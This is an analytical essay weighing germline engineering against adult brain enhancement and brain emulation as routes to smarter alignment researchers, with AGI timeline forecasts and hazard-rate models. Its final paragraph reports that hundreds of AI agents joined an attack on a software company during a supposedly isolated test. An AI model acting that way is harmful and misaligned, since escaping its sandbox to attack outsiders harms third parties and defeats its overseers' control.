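The patent figures allow a rough estimate of what the 300 researchers might gain. On a normal curve, the top and bottom quarters of Lubinski and Benbow's group would be about 0.7 SD apart. If ability explained the whole difference in their patent rates, a gain of 0.2 SD would raise a person's chance of a patent by about a fifth. If alignment research worked the same way, the drug would be worth about 60 extra researchers of the same quality. That would be an excellent return on a cheap pill, though the pill would not produce anyone unlike the researchers the field already has.

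### Many good researchers or a few unprecedented ones?

Those 60 researchers would be valuable if alignment is a large collection of problems that able people can divide up, solve and check, because small gains would then add up much as Bostrom described. If alignment instead depends on an idea that nobody below a certain level of intelligence can have, they might contribute nothing to finding it.

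Yudkowsky's view of the field is even less favourable to small gains. If the field cannot recognise real progress, making everyone in it slightly more productive would mostly add noise. In an old LessWrong debate about Bostrom's proposal, one participant raised a similar worry, expecting cleverer scientists to find cleverer ways to delude themselves. Another replied that more intelligence should still bring a large group closer to the truth if its members cherished different falsehoods. The first answered that people's errors are rarely independent. This objection has some force for alignment researchers, who share many assumptions.

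Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the plan needs a large number of upgraded researchers, and Benson-Tilsen agrees. A commenter told him that one person at 7 SD would probably be enough, because some discoveries do not become easier when more people work on them. The commenter argued that a Manhattan Project of lesser physicists would not have found general relativity as Einstein did. Benson-Tilsen answered that one person has only one pair of hands and one stream of attention, and might prefer to work on something else.

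The same commenter thought that a method for adults might add only 0.2 or 0.3 SD to the few people already at 6 SD. The commenter thought this would still be extremely worthwhile, because people above about 6.3 SD could improve their own ways of thinking much faster than anyone else can. Benson-Tilsen saw no reason to expect a sudden change at that point, and the commenter admitted having very little evidence for one.

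Nobody knows how much intelligence alignment requires. If 6 SD above the mean is enough, a worldwide gain of 3 IQ points could more than triple the number of suitable people, though most of them would probably work on something else. If it takes 7 SD, the same gain would most likely produce nobody suitable.

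## Why did genetic methods come out ahead, and who disagreed?

If alignment needs people at 6 or 7 SD, only a strong method will be enough, and Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering is the one most likely to work. The other pessimists never agreed on how to rank the methods. Benson-Tilsen also has a stake in germline engineering. Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, lists a project of his that aims at "accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses". Someone who has committed years to one method may see the obstacles to other methods more clearly than the obstacles to that one. But he says he would switch if he thought a strong adult method could arrive within a couple of decades.

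In his 2023 list, Yudkowsky set aside modified children as too slow, but his first suggestion was still genetic. He wanted someone to collect the genomes of geniuses and look for variants that affect how an adult brain works rather than how a child's brain develops. A LessWrong commenter recalled that he had also favoured gene therapy for adults in an interview, yet had called work on genetically enhanced babies the third most important project on the planet. Those views are compatible if he thinks a long halt to AI development is possible but would not count on one.

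The footnote in MIRI's 2024 update gave uploading as its only example, but Benson-Tilsen considers uploading research too dangerous to support. When a reader asked whether MIRI would help explore cheap, quick methods of enhancement, the reply was that MIRI would probably do better to encourage others than to do the work itself. In 2025 Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, called Yudkowsky the best thinker on how to reduce the risk from AGI and cited his support for human enhancement. Supporting that goal doesn't settle which method should come first.

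People who expected AGI soon tended not to favor genetic methods. *We have to Upgrade*, whose author expected AGI in three or four years, called brain interfaces one of the most neglected ways to work on AI safety. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* expected neither uploading nor good brain interfaces before AGI. The commenter thought altering embryos would probably take too long to help, and that altering adults would be harder and achieve less.

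### Data from people who already exist

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen answered critics who had told him to work on adults because children need 15 or 20 years to grow up. He conceded that germline engineering is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argued that a strong adult method would probably take decades too.

His main reason is that geneticists already have the data they need. They can compare the DNA and test scores of many living people and see which variants go with higher scores. Nobody has a comparable record of adults who had their brains altered. Manifund lists a planned trial, with two or three participants, of whether an orexin nasal spray reduces the need for sleep.

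The genetic evidence is real but covers a limited range. Benson-Tilsen thinks it almost certain that choosing the right variants could raise an average person's expected IQ by up to about 0.8 SD. He points to polygenic scores that predict differences between siblings, who share most of their family background, so upbringing is unlikely to explain the link. He also cites data in which the scores work the same way up to about 2 SD from the average.

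His aim goes well beyond that range. He wants parents to be able to have a child with an expected IQ of about 175, which is 5 SD above average. By the arithmetic in his 2024 overview, this would require raising the polygenic score by about 15 SD. A more accurate score would reduce that figure, but the genome would still be unlike any that researchers have studied. He lists the effect of raising a score that far as unknown.

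He has an argument for expecting the gains to continue. One person in a million already has ability at roughly this level. If genes account for about as much of those people's ability as they do of anyone else's, adding more helpful variants should keep working at least that far up. For the method to fail, genetic effects would have to stop adding up just beyond the range that researchers have measured, while other influences on intelligence kept adding up. He finds that odd, though he describes the reasoning as unfinished. Strong genetic gains are therefore an extrapolation from the evidence for modest ones, and no adult method has data good enough to support a similar extrapolation.

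Data is only part of the explanation. Adult gene editing could use the same list of variants, but Benson-Tilsen puts its ceiling at about 2 or 3 SD, because some variants have their effect in childhood and an editor would have to reach a vast number of brain cells.

### Slow experiments, one after another

A team developing an adult method would have to try something, wait, measure the result and try again. Benson-Tilsen expects each round to take months at least, and more often years. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in an implant might take several years, and a strong method might need several such increases. Volunteers might also need months or years to develop the ways of thinking that a better brain makes possible, and would show little improvement before then. The team would get only one data point per volunteer, distorted by practice on the tests.

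How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. On an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9, chance alone makes the difference between a person's scores on two sittings vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. A true gain of 30 points would stand out in a single volunteer, even after allowing for practice. A strong method would therefore be easy to recognise once fully developed, but its early versions would probably produce gains too small to detect without large trials.

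Benson-Tilsen says germline engineering allows quicker experiments because most of its unsolved problems concern cells. A laboratory can find out fairly soon whether it has grown a healthy egg from a stem cell, and can check much of the work in animals. Animals are less useful for testing adult methods, because they can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it would help a person with philosophy. Benson-Tilsen slightly overstates this difference. Tests on a monkey with an implant could at least show whether extra connections help it learn a new task, which would let researchers drop some bad ideas early. Animal tests also can't show whether a redesigned genome would produce a brilliant person, so germline engineering has to rely on human data for that.

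More money would help when ideas can be tested at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each idea for an adult method has a one in ten chance of working and takes two years to test. Finding one that works would take about 20 years on average if they are tested one at a time, and about three if they are tested ten at a time. But money would help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, as with successive generations of an implant.

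Benson-Tilsen grants that a large enough effort could change his ranking. He would probably leave his own work to join a Manhattan Project for adult enhancement if it had enough scientists, equipment, volunteers and money to run several lines of research at once. The original Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, and no funder has offered anything close to that for making healthy adults smarter.

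### Working on a finished brain

Two more of his reasons rest partly on established biology. First, adult brains have lost connections and plasticity, which also limits drugs for adult learning. Second, the skull, the membranes around the brain, the immune system and the barrier that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain make it difficult to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes to an adult brain on a large scale. Changing the genome of a single cell in a dish is also difficult, but a laboratory can discard failed attempts and start again.

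Among methods for adults, these obstacles count most against gene editing and transplants. Many small drug molecules cross into the brain without help, and ultrasound passes through the skull. The obstacles don't rule out a drug that could restore a useful kind of plasticity.

He also argues that a growing body protects itself from disruption better than an adult one. Development tends to produce the same important structures despite small differences in genes and surroundings, a tendency biologists call canalization. A developing brain can therefore adjust to a genetic change that is present from conception. In an adult, that process has finished, so the rest of the brain may not adjust to a change in one part.

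This is reasonable, and it doesn't undermine the genetic gains, because the measured effects of variants already include whatever adjustments the body makes. But adult brains still regulate themselves to some extent, for example by weakening synapses when activity stays too high. Nobody knows how well either kind of regulation would work under a change large enough to add 5 SD.

### Who would pay

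Fertility medicine gives parents, doctors and investors reasons to develop germline engineering even if they have no interest in AI. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) has already produced millions of babies, and choosing genes that raise intelligence takes almost the same technology as choosing genes that lower the risk of disease. Separate groups of scientists are already improving the genetic data, the growing of stem cells and the understanding of eggs and sperm. Adult methods have less in common with one another, so a better electrode doesn't help someone developing a drug.

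Benson-Tilsen thinks technologies for enhancing adults would have only niche markets. This is one of his weaker premises, since investors have put large sums into brain interfaces, and drug companies spend heavily on treatments for dementia, epilepsy and sleep disorders. He could fairly reply that nearly all this money goes towards restoring lost abilities. A commenter asked whether preventing brain diseases might be a better project than either kind of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be wonderful, but keeping existing people healthy would not multiply the number of geniuses.

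He also values IVF because it could serve far more people than brain surgery. Wisdom, creativity and persistence are probably harder to raise than intelligence, so he wants enough enhanced people that some will have those qualities by chance. If one person in a hundred had the right combination, about 100 of 10,000 enhanced children would have it.

An adult programme could get the same number by choosing 100 volunteers who had already shown good judgement and learned the field. This seems to be an advantage of adult methods that his argument about scale leaves out. But the treatment might change the volunteers' values. A commenter on the 2024 overview by tsvibt pointed out that nobody knows how to make a mind, human or artificial, more intelligent without changing its preferences. An enhanced child would have no earlier values to lose, but nobody could choose that child's character in advance.

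### Consent and feedback

Another commenter argued on moral grounds for enhancing adults, because they can consent and future children cannot, and thought this made adult methods far more acceptable politically and legally. Benson-Tilsen replied that future children cannot consent to anything, including being born, and that parents have to make many choices for them. He wants clinics to collect reports from enhanced people over several generations, so that later parents can learn whether earlier children felt wronged.

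His reply defends parents' right to choose, but the difference remains. An adult who dislikes a drug or an implant can say so within weeks and often stop using it, while a child has to live with the genome and may be grown up before anyone knows how the choice turned out.

The delay also affects his argument about slow experiments. He says germline engineering probably doesn't need a full test of the finished method, because the variants' effects can already be seen in existing people. This assumes that variants work at 15 SD as they do in the normal range. If they do, he is right, and genetics avoids the slowest step. If they don't, each correction would take most of a childhood, longer than any adult trial. The comparison between the two routes depends more on this assumption than on any other.

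Adult methods would also help sooner once they worked. An alignment researcher could apply the added intelligence to a field they already knew, while an enhanced child would have to grow up and then learn it. Benson-Tilsen calls this logic compelling and says he would like something faster, but he sees no adult method that is likely to work. A commenter added that progress in alignment might depend on years of experience, which would further delay enhanced children's contributions. Benson-Tilsen agreed that education matters but did not think it counted against the programme.

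His own argument for working on enhancement could favour adult methods. He asks readers whether they would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the third in human enhancement. Hardly anyone is trying to develop a strong method for adults, so the next person to try might make an unusually large difference. He would presumably answer that a neglected field is a good choice only if someone can see a way to make progress in it.

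### How large and how fast would genetic gains be?

In a 2023 discussion of Yudkowsky's list, one participant called making a super-genius "almost trivial" with germline engineering, saying it would take a few hundred edits to one cell if scientists knew enough of the variants that cause high intelligence. Others thought this far too confident. One replied that the known variants have a fairly small effect even in total. Another expected genes to interact in complicated ways, since they did not evolve to work independently.

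A commenter on MIRI's update expected large gains to take decades or generations of embryo selection, and noted that no single gene is known to raise IQ above the normal range. Someone replied that no single gene needs to, because the variants known at the time would together add about 30 points in an embryo. This answers the objection about single genes but not the one about time, since children born through ordinary embryo selection have to grow up before the next round can begin, unless laboratories learn to run several rounds in cells.

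Selecting strongly for test scores might also select for harmful traits. One critic argued that scientists cannot measure intelligence accurately enough to rule this out, and that each lesson would take decades and the lives of people who had not consented. Benson-Tilsen answered that IQ is among the most solid measures in psychology, and that genes for higher intelligence seem on the whole to have neutral or slightly good effects on other traits, citing an analysis by Herasight, a company that offers embryo screening. Such results come from people in the normal range of intelligence, so they are more reassuring about a gain of 10 points than about one of 75.

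Law and public opinion could also slow the genetic route. A critic pointed to national bans, professional societies that want a ten-year moratorium, and hostile polls. Benson-Tilsen replied that the bans mainly concern gene editing, whereas he prefers selecting among natural chromosomes, though he did not know whether the bans would cover that. He preferred a 2020 Pew Research Center survey to the hostile polls. It found much support for changing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, but respondents generally called doing so to make a baby more intelligent a misuse of technology. Regulators might also hesitate over brain surgery on healthy adults, but they would not first have to lift a ban on heritable changes.

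### The 2026 funding round

The ranking had some influence on funding in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". It planned to give $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of its expected total for all 2026 rounds. It invited charities and companies to propose technical research on enhancement or philosophical research on how people should use it.

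The fund's stated reason was that enhancement would help humans keep pace with AI, "both economically and ecologically". Yudkowsky and Soares reject that hope, but the same research could help their plan.

Benson-Tilsen was one of several recommenders, without the final say. He published his own wishes before the deadline of 8 July. An ideal application, he wrote, would explain how a specific technology could greatly raise intelligence, set out the steps to a working version, identify the main obstacles and propose a project to tackle them. He admitted that this was unrealistic and that a good project might do only part of it. He also wanted applicants to take ethics and public opinion seriously, and thought a project that ignored them would probably fail. His interests followed his ranking:

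| Area | What he hoped to see | His attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Work on epigenetic marks, chromosomes, stem cells and genetic data | First choice, with a separate list of projects |
| Brain interfaces | Analysis of how they could make people smarter; more connections with fewer dead neurons | Interested, but unsure how to speed them up |
| Adult gene editing | Better delivery to brain cells; estimates of the gain once childhood is over | Doubtful that the gain would be large |
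| Brain emulation | An argument that the research is safe | Unwilling to support it otherwise |
| General brain research | What limits human thinking; tests that detect genuine gains | Interested |
| Software | Tools that help groups share information and reason well | Open, but hard to convince |

A few million dollars could not pay for the large adult programme he says he would join, but it could fund some of what such a programme lacks. In particular, it could fund a test of hard thinking that people cannot improve at just by practising, which would benefit every adult trial.

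The fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026, and no announcement of grants from the round had turned up by early October. Some applicants may already have received money, because the fund makes smaller "speculation grants" during a round and normally requires one before considering an application.

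## Could any route deliver before superhuman AI?

Smarter researchers can help with alignment only if they finish their work before AGI arrives. Whether a route can help therefore depends on its time to impact, which is how long it takes to develop the method, deliver it to a person, and get that person to the point of doing useful work.

An alignment researcher could take a new pill and use it the same week. A large change to an adult brain might take months or years to produce benefits, and an enhanced child would need about 20 years to grow up. For an upload, most of the delay would come from scanning an entire brain. davidad allowed ten years for the scan in his cost estimates. Logan Collins, who presented an X-ray method at the workshop where davidad spoke, is aiming for one year.

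### Published estimates

Few people have put dates on any of this, and most of the dates come from forum posts and comments:

| Route | Estimate | Who and when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Before 2040, perhaps sooner | davidad, 2023 | Unlimited funding |
| Emulation | 15 years and about $500 billion | *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, 2023 | davidad's plan |
| Emulation | 48% chance by 2039 | Manifold, a prediction market, quoted by a commenter on tsvibt's overview | None given |
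| Emulation | Not within about 15 years | Bostrom, 2014 | None given |
| Basic map of a human brain | 2040, 2050 or later | Byrnes, 2026 | A map only, not a working model |
| Brain interfaces | About 15 years | *We have to Upgrade*, 2023 | "Very big error bars" |
| More than 25,000 electrodes | 2028 | Neuralink, 2025 | A company's plan, for the device only |
| Recording every human neuron | 2104 | Norman, 2023 | The old growth rate continues, though it implies a later date |
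| Ultrasound interface | At least 10 years, or about 30 | *Not prosthetics*, 2026 | With much help from AI, or without it |
| Links between two brains | "Probably" feasible soon | tsvibt, 2024 | No date given |
| Any strong adult method | Decades | Benson-Tilsen, 2026 | No Manhattan Project |
| Any large upgrade | 30 years at the earliest | Commenter, 2023 | Radical breakthroughs and looser medical rules |
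| Substantial enhancement | 50 to 75 years | Another commenter, 2023 | None given |
| Germline engineering | 20 to 25 years | Commenter, 2026 | Counted from the birth of an enhanced child |

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of when a drug, stimulator or training course could produce strong enhancement, though weak versions are already on sale.

Most of these estimates cover only the first part of the wait for results. A 15-year estimate for brain interfaces, made in early 2023, means a device in about 2038 and useful research some time after that. The commenter who gave 30 years thought that even a proven method for making chimpanzees smarter would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and trials before doctors could use it on people.

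The emulation dates are especially uncertain. Another commenter pointed out that Manifold is weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because its users have more reason to bet on questions that will pay out soon. The missing knowledge of how neurons change over time is a better reason to doubt the date in davidad's plan than the computing hardware is. A critic of the plan doubted that manufacturers could mass-produce suitable computers by 2040, because he or she thought an upload would need three-dimensional chips, more like a brain. More recent estimates of the hardware are much lower, so computing probably won't delay the plan.

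The commenter who gave 50 to 75 years for enhancement had started a neuroscience PhD to work on it, and at first expected substantial enhancement in 15 to 30 years and AGI in 80 to 100. By 2023 the commenter's AGI estimate had fallen to one to five years, while the enhancement estimate had more than doubled. The commenter blamed part of the delay on academic institutions that support curing disease but obstruct attempts to raise people's abilities above normal.

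### Rating the routes in two hours

Norman and Lisa Thiergart ran what seems to be the only group exercise that compared these timelines. It took place in January 2023 and lasted two hours, according to their write-up, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. Sixteen technical researchers and other specialists attended. After an opening talk by davidad, they listed ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment and sorted them into six applications:

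- using brain recordings to teach AI systems what people know and value;
- enhancing people, for example by letting researchers share ideas directly between brains;
- studying how people form values, so that developers can train AI systems in a similar way;
- cyborgism, which at this workshop included brain devices as well as language models;
- whole brain emulation, perhaps with a team of uploads working on alignment together;
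- using people's brain responses as a reward signal when training AI.

Only enhancement, cyborgism and emulation would give the field more capable researchers. The other three would use brain data to make AI systems behave better.

Participants then chose a group, and each group ranked the six applications on one question. The timing group had to assume that neuroscience went very well. The feasibility group assumed that the necessary devices and AI methods already existed. The impact group assumed that every application would succeed, and it ignored the date of AGI. Nobody joined the cost group, so the organisers quickly ranked the costs themselves.

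The applications that participants expected to help most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. One exception was cyborgism, which participants thought would be slow and difficult but did not expect to help much even if it succeeded. Cost was not clearly related to timing or impact, though the more feasible applications seemed cheaper.

These rankings are weak evidence. With only six items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and each ranking came from one small group with little time to think. The instructions also removed most of the risk from each question, so the rankings do not show which application had the best overall chance of helping before AGI.

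A reader objected to the low rating for cyborgism, arguing that companies could sell such tools and that researchers could quickly tell whether they helped. The reader was right about the software, since many researchers now use language models every day, but versions that rely on brain recordings remain far off.

The write-up recommends exploring several routes while so little is known, and participants agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain. The main concern was that hardware develops slowly and might arrive after AGI. Thiergart grew more worried about this later that year. In her talk *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, she cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, which would mean 2028. She also warned that regulation and moral objections could slow emulation.

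### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasts from 2026 are decades apart, partly because they are about different things. In July, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires a program to pass several tests, including a written conversation in which it must seem human. The second adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car. A system could pass them all without being AGI in the pessimists' sense.

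*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, used a more demanding definition, under which AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050. This implies only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

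The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that focuses on when AI will automate the work of AI companies, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI agents can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, a non-profit that tests these agents, found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. If the doubling continued, agents would reach the same success rate on tasks that take a working year in the second half of 2028. That is a long extrapolation, because METR considers its current measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Success on software tasks also doesn't guarantee success at research.

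Benson-Tilsen's forecast is much later than most of these. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he gave a 3 to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and a median of about 2075. He called the figures guesses and thought the reasons behind them mattered more.

His main reason is that AGI probably needs several important new ideas about intelligence. He thinks these depend on a few exceptional thinkers building on one another's work, so adding computers or ordinary researchers does little to make them arrive sooner. He also rejects the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can name an obstacle to it. Engineers have to know how to make a bridge stand, and being unable to think of a reason for it to fall isn't enough.

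In 2026, Benson-Tilsen argued more narrowly against giving AGI more than about an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years. He wrote that current systems are good at tasks for which people have left many examples, and that they may be copying the results of human intelligence without having much of their own. They need far more data than people do and are worse at inventing useful concepts. He also expected AI to speed up AI research less than many people assume, because writing code was never the bottleneck in the most important work.

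Some results from 2026 count against him. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. In March the best AI system scored about 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under comparable conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Training on similar games may have helped, but copying human examples is a poor explanation for such a large gain. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

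Other evidence fits his view better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle the matter, and newer models may do better, but these failures support his claim that writing code is not the hardest part of research.

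His 2023 estimate of 3 to 10% now looks too low. His narrower claim is still reasonable, because well-informed forecasters disagree by decades and alignment may require solving problems without quick feedback, which nobody has shown AI can do.

### What is an earlier method worth?

Benson-Tilsen uses a simple model to argue that slow methods are worth developing even if AGI will probably come first. It relies on a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose this is 5% every year:

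1. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is 95%.
2. The chance of getting through 40 years is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%.
3. The chance of getting through 50 years is about 8%.
4. A plan that makes the world safe in 40 years instead of 50 therefore raises the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points.

At a hazard rate of 10%, the same ten years are worth about 1 point. He considers even that a large benefit, since everyone's life is at stake.

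*The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022) gives a more detailed version. In its model, enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after someone invents the method. They then work through ten successive stages of research, each taking two years on average. With a 5% hazard rate, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points. Having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 1.8 points, or by 3.1 if the hazard rate is 3%.

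The model also implies, though he doesn't mention it, that even if the method existed today, the enhanced people would finish before AGI only about 13.5% of the time. If the method worked on alignment researchers who needed two years to adjust instead of 20, their chance would be about 34%. This difference is the strongest numerical argument for methods that work on adults.

A similar calculation, also not his, compares a route that delivers in 10 years with one that delivers in 25. The last column gives the point at which the two are equally good. At a hazard rate of 5%, for example, the faster route is better if it is more than 46% as likely to work as the slower one.

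| Hazard rate | No AGI by year 10 | No AGI by year 25 | No AGI by year 40 | Break-even for the faster route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 67% | 86% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 45% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 13% | 46% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 1% | 21% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures correspond to a hazard rate of about 2%, and the later Metaculus date to about 11%. Someone who accepts the Metaculus date should therefore prefer a 10-year adult method even if it is only about a fifth as likely to work as germline engineering. Under Benson-Tilsen's own 2023 forecast, the adult method would have to be roughly 80 to 90% as likely to work to be preferable. This difference in forecasts alone could explain much of the disagreement about genetic methods.

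A constant hazard rate is probably unrealistic. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI in the next ten years, but only a 1% chance in each later year because current methods have stalled. Both routes would arrive after that decade, and the faster one would again need to be 86% as likely to work as the slower one. Expecting AGI soon favours adult methods only if they can arrive during the period of greatest risk, and few published estimates suggest they will.

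The model also assumes that AGI kills everyone unless the plan finishes first, and that the plan always works if it finishes in time. For someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, all the gains would be one-fifth as large. This would not change the ranking of the two routes, but it would make both less valuable compared with other ways of spending the money.

Benson-Tilsen adds that funders can collectively neglect slow projects even if they are right that AGI is probably close. If each of them pays only for the most urgent work, nobody pays for work that would help in 30 years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers a world in which AI research is not fully automated until about 2045. In that world, people working on AI safety would have 20 more years to gather money and understanding, but might lack good ways to spend the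 money. An enhancement programme begun in the 2020s could be one such way.

### How long would a pause have to last?

tsvibt describes Yudkowsky's plan as using enhancement to escape during an unstable delay in building AGI. A pause and faster enhancement research work together, and if enhancement is the only way out, a year gained on either is worth about the same. The former neuroscience student thought that, for the same effort, it was easier to lengthen the delay than to shorten the research, and wanted about 20 years.

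Twenty years would probably be too short for the whole plan. In Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model, enhanced people take about 40 years to solve alignment after the method appears. If a method for adults took 15 years to develop and researchers needed two years to get used to it, the total would be about 37 years. Enhanced researchers might work much faster than he assumed, but nobody has evidence about how fast.

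Even an imperfect pause could help a great deal. If it cut the annual hazard rate from 5% to 1%, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 13% to 67%. A long pause would also make speed less important, which improves the case for germline engineering. If the pause seemed likely to collapse after 15 years, adult methods would look better again.

The pauses so far have been much shorter and have covered single companies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused more of its training until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI but did not agree to stop developing it. President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

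One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggested that brain interfaces could help secure a pause by letting American and Chinese leaders prove they were telling the truth about a treaty. But no existing device can do this reliably, and each side would have to trust the equipment.

### What could more money do?

The $500 billion estimate for uploading is far beyond any charity's budget, but technology companies could afford it. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and other equipment.

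Davidad said he would start about ten projects at once when asked what he would do first with $1 billion. Separate teams would try different ways of labelling proteins, build an X-ray beamline for brains, grow organoids, design factories for microscopes and finish emulating the worm.

Another participant in the uploading dialogue proposes starting with six microscopes, then buying 60, then 600, as each stage succeeds. If the price fell by 20% every time the total number doubled, the last of 600,000 microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. If the first cost $200,000, the last would cost less than $3,000, which seems optimistic for precision equipment. Even at that price, the microscopes would not show how a neuron learns.

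Norman and Thiergart warned in the workshop write-up that a field can also run out of skilled people before it runs out of money. They thought investors interested in medicine or entertainment might pay for much of the work but might not care whether it helped with alignment. One commenter thought governments could attract companies by promising in advance to buy a successful brain interface. Such a promise could bring in more engineers, but it wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for several years.

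### Could AI speed up the research?

A commenter on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's overview was surprised that it did not suggest handing the whole problem to a sufficiently advanced AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that AI might help with parts of the research, but that people would still have to do a lot of it and should start now. The commenter answered that AI would speed up the same hard work, and that we would find out by how much in the next few years.

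davidad gave the most specific forecast of what AI could do for emulation. He expected it to speed up the tasks in this order:

1. Tracing neurons through images. Deep learning had been helping with this since 2017.
2. Turning a map of the brain's connections into a model of its activity.
3. Controlling microscopes so that they gather more information from less light or fewer electrons.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue.
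5. Planning their manufacture and managing repairs. He thought this would require something close to a superintelligence that could run a fleet of robots without human help.

The order runs roughly from software to physical work. Suppose a 15-year project needs five years for tasks that AI could do almost instantly, and ten years for building equipment and running experiments. AI would then cut the total to about ten years, however good it was at the software. Robots could shorten those ten years, but brain tissue would still take time to grow and people would still take time to learn.

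If a model failed, AI assistants could check all the known possible causes at once, but they might not notice that everyone had left out an important part of biology. Sandberg suggested practising on a made-up brain. Researchers would take an artificial neural network they already understood, convert it into realistic neurons, simulate a scan of them and try to recover the original network. AI could run many such tests quickly, and the tests would catch mistakes in the method, but they could not reveal a process that nobody had known to include.

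AI assistants will probably speed up AI research more than brain research, because AI research needs far fewer laboratories, animals and volunteers. Enhancement could therefore fall further behind AI even if both fields speed up. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings.

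The critic of davidad's plan raised the more basic problem that an AI powerful enough to make uploading possible by 2040 would probably make uploads pointless, because someone would already have used the same abilities to build something more capable. The objection applies mainly to the last items on davidad's list. A program that traces neurons can be extremely useful without being able to run a factory or deceive anyone, so the early gains look fairly safe.

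A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thought emulation was one of the more promising things to attempt with the first AGI, which could develop it much faster than people could, but warned against letting an untrusted AI read from and write to human brains. Researchers could at least test an AI-designed electrode in animals, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could check an AI's solution to alignment. But animal tests would be much less likely to reveal a subtle change in what a person wanted.

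Developers already have trouble controlling AI systems that can do advanced technical work. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the software company Hugging Face the previous month, during what should have been an isolated test. If developers are to use AI to design brain implants or emulate people, they will have to solve some of the control problem before the enhanced researchers can help.
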